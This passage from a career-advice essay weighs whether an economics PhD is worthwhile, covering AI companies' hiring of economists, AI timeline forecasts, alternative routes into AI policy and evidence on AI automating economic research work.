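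These jobs give economists data that outsiders lack, and perhaps a say in what the companies build. McCrory says his team wants to find out whether Anthropic can direct its technology towards helping workers rather than replacing them. In a talk covered by The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026), he admitted that he doesn't know if this is possible.

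Economists who work for AI companies may not be able to speak freely about them. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fundraising group that Anthropic backs, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers in the technology industry wouldn't let them publish. He didn't name the companies, so nobody can check the claim. Stephen Casper of Harvard thinks the prospect of such jobs narrows what researchers choose to study and recommend even before a company hires them. Pamela Mishkin, who once led economic research at OpenAI, raises a different problem, which is that governments can't tell from records of how people use a chatbot whether those people are about to lose their jobs.

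The companies say the research serves the public. A Google spokesman told Tiku that decision-makers need more research and data, and Jack Clark, head of the Anthropic Institute, has said the company produces better data for the world even when the results reflect badly on AI. The institute has promised to report candidly on what it learns. McCrory's scenario of a sharp fall in workers' share of income is some evidence of candour, because it is not good publicity. But outsiders can judge only the findings that a company releases. Jones, Korinek and Imas can return to their universities, which gives them more independence than an employee who has no other job to return to.

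These appointments aren't a good guide to new graduates' prospects, because Jones and Imas hold named chairs and Korinek was already a professor and an adviser to Anthropic. The Anthropic Institute is also recruiting a small analytical staff. Those jobs may be more realistic for new graduates, although the announcement doesn't mention an economics doctorate as a requirement.

The departures may make independent economists more valuable. Kinder told Tiku that there "isn't an endless bench" of experts who know the technology well and have the public's trust. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that as AI companies draw professors and students away from universities, society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what they build. An economist who stays at a university could help supply that expertise, if a university job is available.

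## Arguments against: time, incentives and other routes

80,000 Hours lists several drawbacks of an economics PhD. The pay is low and the hours are long. Students work with so little structure and feedback that they can become stressed or lose motivation. For five to seven years they see only academia, so they learn little about what other work might suit them. Many then end up in jobs with a lot of teaching.

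Low pay is probably the least serious argument against the PhD. David Reinstein, who taught economics in Britain for 15 years before joining the research organisation Rethink Priorities, wrote in 2022 that students typically pay no fees and often get a decent stipend. The larger cost is the salary someone good at mathematics could earn elsewhere.

Bryan Caplan conceded on the economics site Econlib in 2005 that the degree is painful, but he doubted that it is more painful than a doctorate in mathematics or history, or than an ordinary job. He also thought that a student could quite feasibly finish in four years. Robin Hanson replied that he had done so without having studied economics before.

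The route has since become longer. Reinstein points out that admission is now more competitive and that many applicants first do a "pre-doc", one or two years of full-time work as a research assistant. The 80,000 Hours review's figure of five to seven years for the doctorate doesn't include this. Someone who starts a pre-doc in autumn 2027 would finish the doctorate between 2033 and 2036.

A pre-doc does give applicants a paid way to find out whether they are good at research before they commit to a PhD. Hanson told 80,000 Hours that strong grades are not a very good sign of fit, because students who earn them may not be able to choose good research questions and make progress on them alone. The GRE threshold therefore helps applicants judge their chances of admission, but not whether they will be good at research.

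Reinstein also warns of "value drift". Students spend years among people who care about publishing in leading journals, and may come to treat publication as the goal. 80,000 Hours mentions the narrow exposure to academia only as a drawback because students learn less about other careers, but a gradual change of aims could be worse for someone who chose the degree to do good. Students can limit the damage by leaving after about two years, usually with a master's degree. Reinstein suggests that starting a PhD and considering whether to leave at that point may be better than paying for a separate master's, since he regards many separate master's programs as money-makers for the university.

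### AI timelines and the length of the degree

A student who goes straight into a doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish between 2032 and 2034. Some people who work on AI think the most important decisions about it will be made before then.

In an interview recorded on 7 May 2026, Benjamin Todd, the cofounder of 80,000 Hours, discussed the shorter timelines in terms of when AI research itself would be automated. According to Qureshi (2026), who interviewed him, forecasters Todd considers well calibrated gave about a 10% chance that this automation would begin in 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic has put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028, when the student would be partway through the second year of classes. Todd thinks automated research could then produce about five years of AI progress in one year.

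The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, gives much later dates for a broader milestone, which is AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting events, expected it in 2047.

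Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because an AI could automate AI research and still be a worse lawyer than a good human. But if Todd is right about the speed-up, AI should reach the broader milestone within a few years of automating AI research. Someone who accepts both Clark's 60% and a date of 2050 would have to expect a much weaker speed-up than Todd does.

In early 2023, Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, used estimates from a public forecasting site to calculate how much a six-year delay would reduce the value of a career. The forecasters gave a 91% chance that AGI had not yet arrived and a 41% chance that it would take more than six years. If work done after AGI is worthless, someone who delays that long keeps 41/91 of their career's value, or 45%. The delay is worthwhile only if the degree multiplies the person's impact by more than about 2.2.

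Clark's figure of a 60% chance by the end of 2028 makes the test harder, because it leaves at most 40% of the value for someone who graduates in 2032 or later. The degree would then have to multiply their impact by at least 2.5. With a median date of 2050, the chance that the milestone arrives before 2034 is below one half, so a multiple of less than two is enough.

Lawsen did not want people to base the decision on such calculations. He thought the forecasts were unreliable and that it was very unlikely all later work would be useless. He mainly argued that the fit between a particular person and a particular PhD can easily matter more than the timeline. He also pointed out that people who skip the degree get a different career, not the same one six years earlier, and spend its first years learning the basics.

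A reader objected that shorter timelines should at least mean that someone needs to be a better fit for a PhD to justify doing one. That seems right, and is compatible with most of what Lawsen says. Fit varies greatly between people, while a shorter timeline makes long training less valuable for nearly everyone.

Lawsen also compared a PhD to a first research job, since students produce research before they graduate. One of his examples was Collin Burns, who had written a notable AI paper by the second year of his doctorate. This reply is weaker for economics, where students take classes for the first two years, so someone who enters in 2027 would do little research before 2029.

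Todd's advice on timing helps the student more. He argues that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, because people's influence varies greatly with career stage. A new graduate can do much less in the next two years than a senior official can, and so gives up less by training for a later period.

### Freedom to choose a topic

80,000 Hours relies on Caplan for its claim that economists can work on important topics, but Hanson, its other main source, described incentives that pull them away from such topics. According to 80,000 Hours' published notes, Hanson said that people trying to do good benefit most from a broad understanding of how the world works, and gain less and less from studying one topic in greater depth. The profession instead rewards impressive, detailed progress on hard questions that many others are also working on. Researchers tend to cluster around fashionable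 topics because work on them is easier to publish.

Hanson suggested that people who dislike these incentives could first earn tenure, which he expected to take 7 to 11 years, and then choose their own topics. If that period includes the doctorate, a student who enters in 2027 would get tenure between 2034 and 2038. If it starts after graduation, tenure would come between 2039 and 2045. Anyone who takes Clark's forecast seriously will find either timeline too slow.

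Caplan and Hanson disagree less than they first appear to, because Caplan compares economics with other professions, while Hanson compares it with research chosen purely for the good it does. Economists can have more freedom than sociologists and still have strong reasons to follow fashion. Hanson backed Caplan in the comments on the 2005 post, writing that he had done a lot of work that others might call philosophy or psychology. He added that an economist must be able to write and publish interesting things.

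Caplan and Hanson differ over the years before tenure. Caplan thought that even in those years, economists "probably" would not have to research topics they don't care about. But he and Hanson both made their careers at George Mason University, and Fabio Rojas, another commenter, pointed out that Caplan's department values unconventional work. At most universities, Rojas wrote, pay rises depend on publishing in a few leading journals, so the pressure continues after tenure. Barkley Rosser, who had watched many colleagues go through the process, said that few of them returned to the subject they had put aside, because by the time they had tenure they were too tired or too committed to other work. If Rosser is right, Hanson's plan often fails even for people who get tenure.

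More recent testimony gives Caplan more support. Reinstein warned that leading journals may expect authors to tie their work to governments' existing priorities. Philip Trammell, who contributed to the post, replied that this "oft-lamented tension" doesn't really exist at present. Kevin Kuruc found that mainstream topics help in getting a first academic job but matter little after that. But Trammell and Kuruc both succeeded in working on global priorities, and people who gave up on such topics are less likely to write about the experience.

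AI has also become a more fashionable subject in economics since Hanson spoke. Leading economists and AI companies are now interested in its effect on growth and employment, so an economist no longer needs to wait for tenure to study either. By Hanson's reasoning, fashionable subjects are more important than average, but an extra researcher adds less where many already work. An extra economist could therefore contribute most on neglected questions, perhaps including much of the economics of existential risk, but the career incentives to study these are the weakest.

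### Whether AI policy work requires the degree

Reinstein's post is the most direct challenge to the recommendation from someone with the degree. He considers economics one of the stronger choices for readers who have already decided to do a PhD. But he thinks that for many careers, perhaps most, people could learn nearly all the relevant skills without one. He writes that with enough motivation and some feedback, they could reproduce the first year or two of the training on their own. This fits Hanson's remark about diminishing returns to advanced economics.

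Self-study doesn't provide a credential, however. An anonymous contributor to the post, who was about to start a doctorate, says that government and some think tanks value the degree for its own sake. Hanson said that research jobs at think tanks generally require a PhD or a law degree, with very rare exceptions. University research jobs do too. The anonymous contributor thinks the case for an economics PhD is strongest in global health and development, where the World Bank and similar employers respect the degree and have many openings. Reinstein sees promising uses of economic theory in theoretical work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), but warns that supportive supervisors may be hard to find.

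Other routes into AI policy are mostly shorter:

| Route | Usual length in the US | Finish if started in autumn 2027 | Work it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics PhD | 5–7 years | 2032–2034 | Research on growth, jobs and competition |
| Machine learning PhD | 5–6 years | 2032–2033 | Technical standards, testing of AI systems |
| Law degree | 3 years | 2030 | Legislation and regulation |
| Policy master's | 1–2 years | 2028–2029 | Government and think-tank policy jobs |
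| Direct entry | A few months | Early 2028 | Operations, communications, junior policy jobs |

A machine learning PhD takes about as long as one in economics, so timelines don't favour either much. Machine learning students gain technical knowledge that governments lack, and their research can bear on AI from the start. Hanson thought law was a better fit than economics where legal issues are very important, but that the prestige of economics often gives it an advantage for people who suit both.

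80,000 Hours has pointed people interested in AI policy towards other subjects. Its *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised July 2023) recommends the path particularly to people who can get into a top graduate school in "law, policy, international relations or machine learning". Economics isn't on the list, although policy schools teach a good deal of it. The article also advises against entry-level jobs in the executive branch, where promotion is slow, and recommends a law degree or a relevant master's instead, as a way to start higher up.

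A notice at the top of that advice now refers readers to a November 2025 article, *The US AI policy landscape*, for the organisation's most up-to-date analysis. In the May 2026 interview, Todd named economists among the specialists the field needs, alongside lawyers, historians and engineers. 80,000 Hours therefore still sees a place for economists in work on AI, but hasn't made the economics PhD a standard route into it.

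Todd also said that people can move into policy and government roles in a couple of months without a background in AI. He suggests taking a short course, talking to people at the organisations they want to join, sending many applications and producing one piece of work to show employers. This seems to conflict with the 2023 warning about entry-level federal jobs, unless the quick openings are mainly in nonprofits, think tanks and congressional offices.

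Lawsen thought it a mistake to start a PhD for work that doesn't require one without first checking whether it's possible to go straight into that work. Someone who fails to find a job in six months can still apply for a PhD the following year, and will know more about which questions policymakers need economists to answer.

### AI doing economists' work

The case for spending years learning economic analysis also depends on what that analysis will be worth at the end. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, said in October 2026 that if he had his old job back and could have either current AI systems or 20 staff with PhDs or on their way to one, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" take the AI (Irwin, 2026, *AI economic research is getting really good*).

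Furman had just launched a website of economic data and analysis that he built in his spare time, mostly with Anthropic's Claude. He considers AI output more reliable on facts than any human's if the user adds fact-checking agents, but less creative than the best economists' work. In another experiment, a system he built turned a short prompt into a 65-page paper in about six hours, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). He thought the paper wasn't good enough for a mid-level journal.

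After former colleagues objected, Furman (2026) explained himself in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*. He estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the CEA's staff of 35 did in his time. As a junior staffer under President Clinton, he tracked data, wrote memos and drafted reports. He believes AI under senior direction could do 95% of that work but could not replace him as chair, because a chair spends most of the time briefing the president, testifying to Congress and persuading people.

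Furman thinks a job's exposure to AI depends on its tasks rather than on the person's ability or even seniority. He thinks that most junior staff at the National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions, are probably safer than some senior economists at the CEA. This weakens the case for the PhD, which trains people mainly in analysis. People with law or policy degrees are at least as well suited to building coalitions as people with economics PhDs.

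Other economists gave several reasons to doubt his conclusion, reported in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026). Jared Bernstein, who chaired the CEA under President Biden, said the work is highly tailored to what a president needs that day and depends on reading the room. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, asked where senior economists would come from if nobody hired junior ones. Casey Mulligan, chief economist at the Department of Health and Human Services, had built AI tools at two federal offices. The tools made research faster and better, and the offices then needed more economists because demand for the work rose.

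Sahm went further in a Bloomberg column, as reported by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026). She argued that the CEA's most important task is to stop bad ideas. Her example was a memo that Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate, wrote as a CEA staffer in the 1960s against a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. She wrote that staff economists on leave from universities find it easier to say no than political appointees do, because they have less to lose. That is a good argument for having independent experts in the room, and most of them get there through a doctorate. But it doesn't rebut Furman's point about the routine analysis, which took up most of the staff's time.

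Mulligan's experience is the best evidence against Furman because it comes from offices that used the tools, though only two of them. Todd gives an example of the same effect over a longer period. Cash machines halved the number of staff each bank branch needed, which made branches cheaper to open, and total teller employment rose for 20 years. It fell once customers could bank by smartphone. Employment of economists could likewise be rising now and falling by the time a student who starts a PhD in 2027 looks for work.

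Employment data don't settle whether AI is affecting economists' jobs. EconoTimes reports that a Yale Budget Lab analysis dated 14 October 2026 found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, also found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 relative to other groups. But Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that since late 2022 unemployment had risen more in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young, because people were taking longer to find new jobs. All three cover broad groups of workers, among whom PhD economists are a tiny minority, so even a large effect on economists might not show up in any of them.

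The Stanford study of young workers is more useful for deciding what to learn. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks. It has risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentorship. They caution that these patterns don't prove that AI is the cause.

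The first two years of an economics PhD consist largely of codified knowledge, and Reinstein thought people could learn much of it alone even before AI tutors were any good. The dissertation is closer to an apprenticeship. In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) divides knowledge work into producing an output, verifying that it is correct and judging whether it was what anyone wanted. AI has made producing the output much easier. If verification and judgement remain scarce, the later years of the degree will hold their value better than the earlier ones, which weakens the case for leaving with a master's.

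AI may also make those later years harder to reach. Pre-docs spend much of their time on data work that Furman says AI now does well. Professors who need fewer assistants will offer fewer of these positions, which applicants use to get the letters of recommendation that doctoral programmes want.
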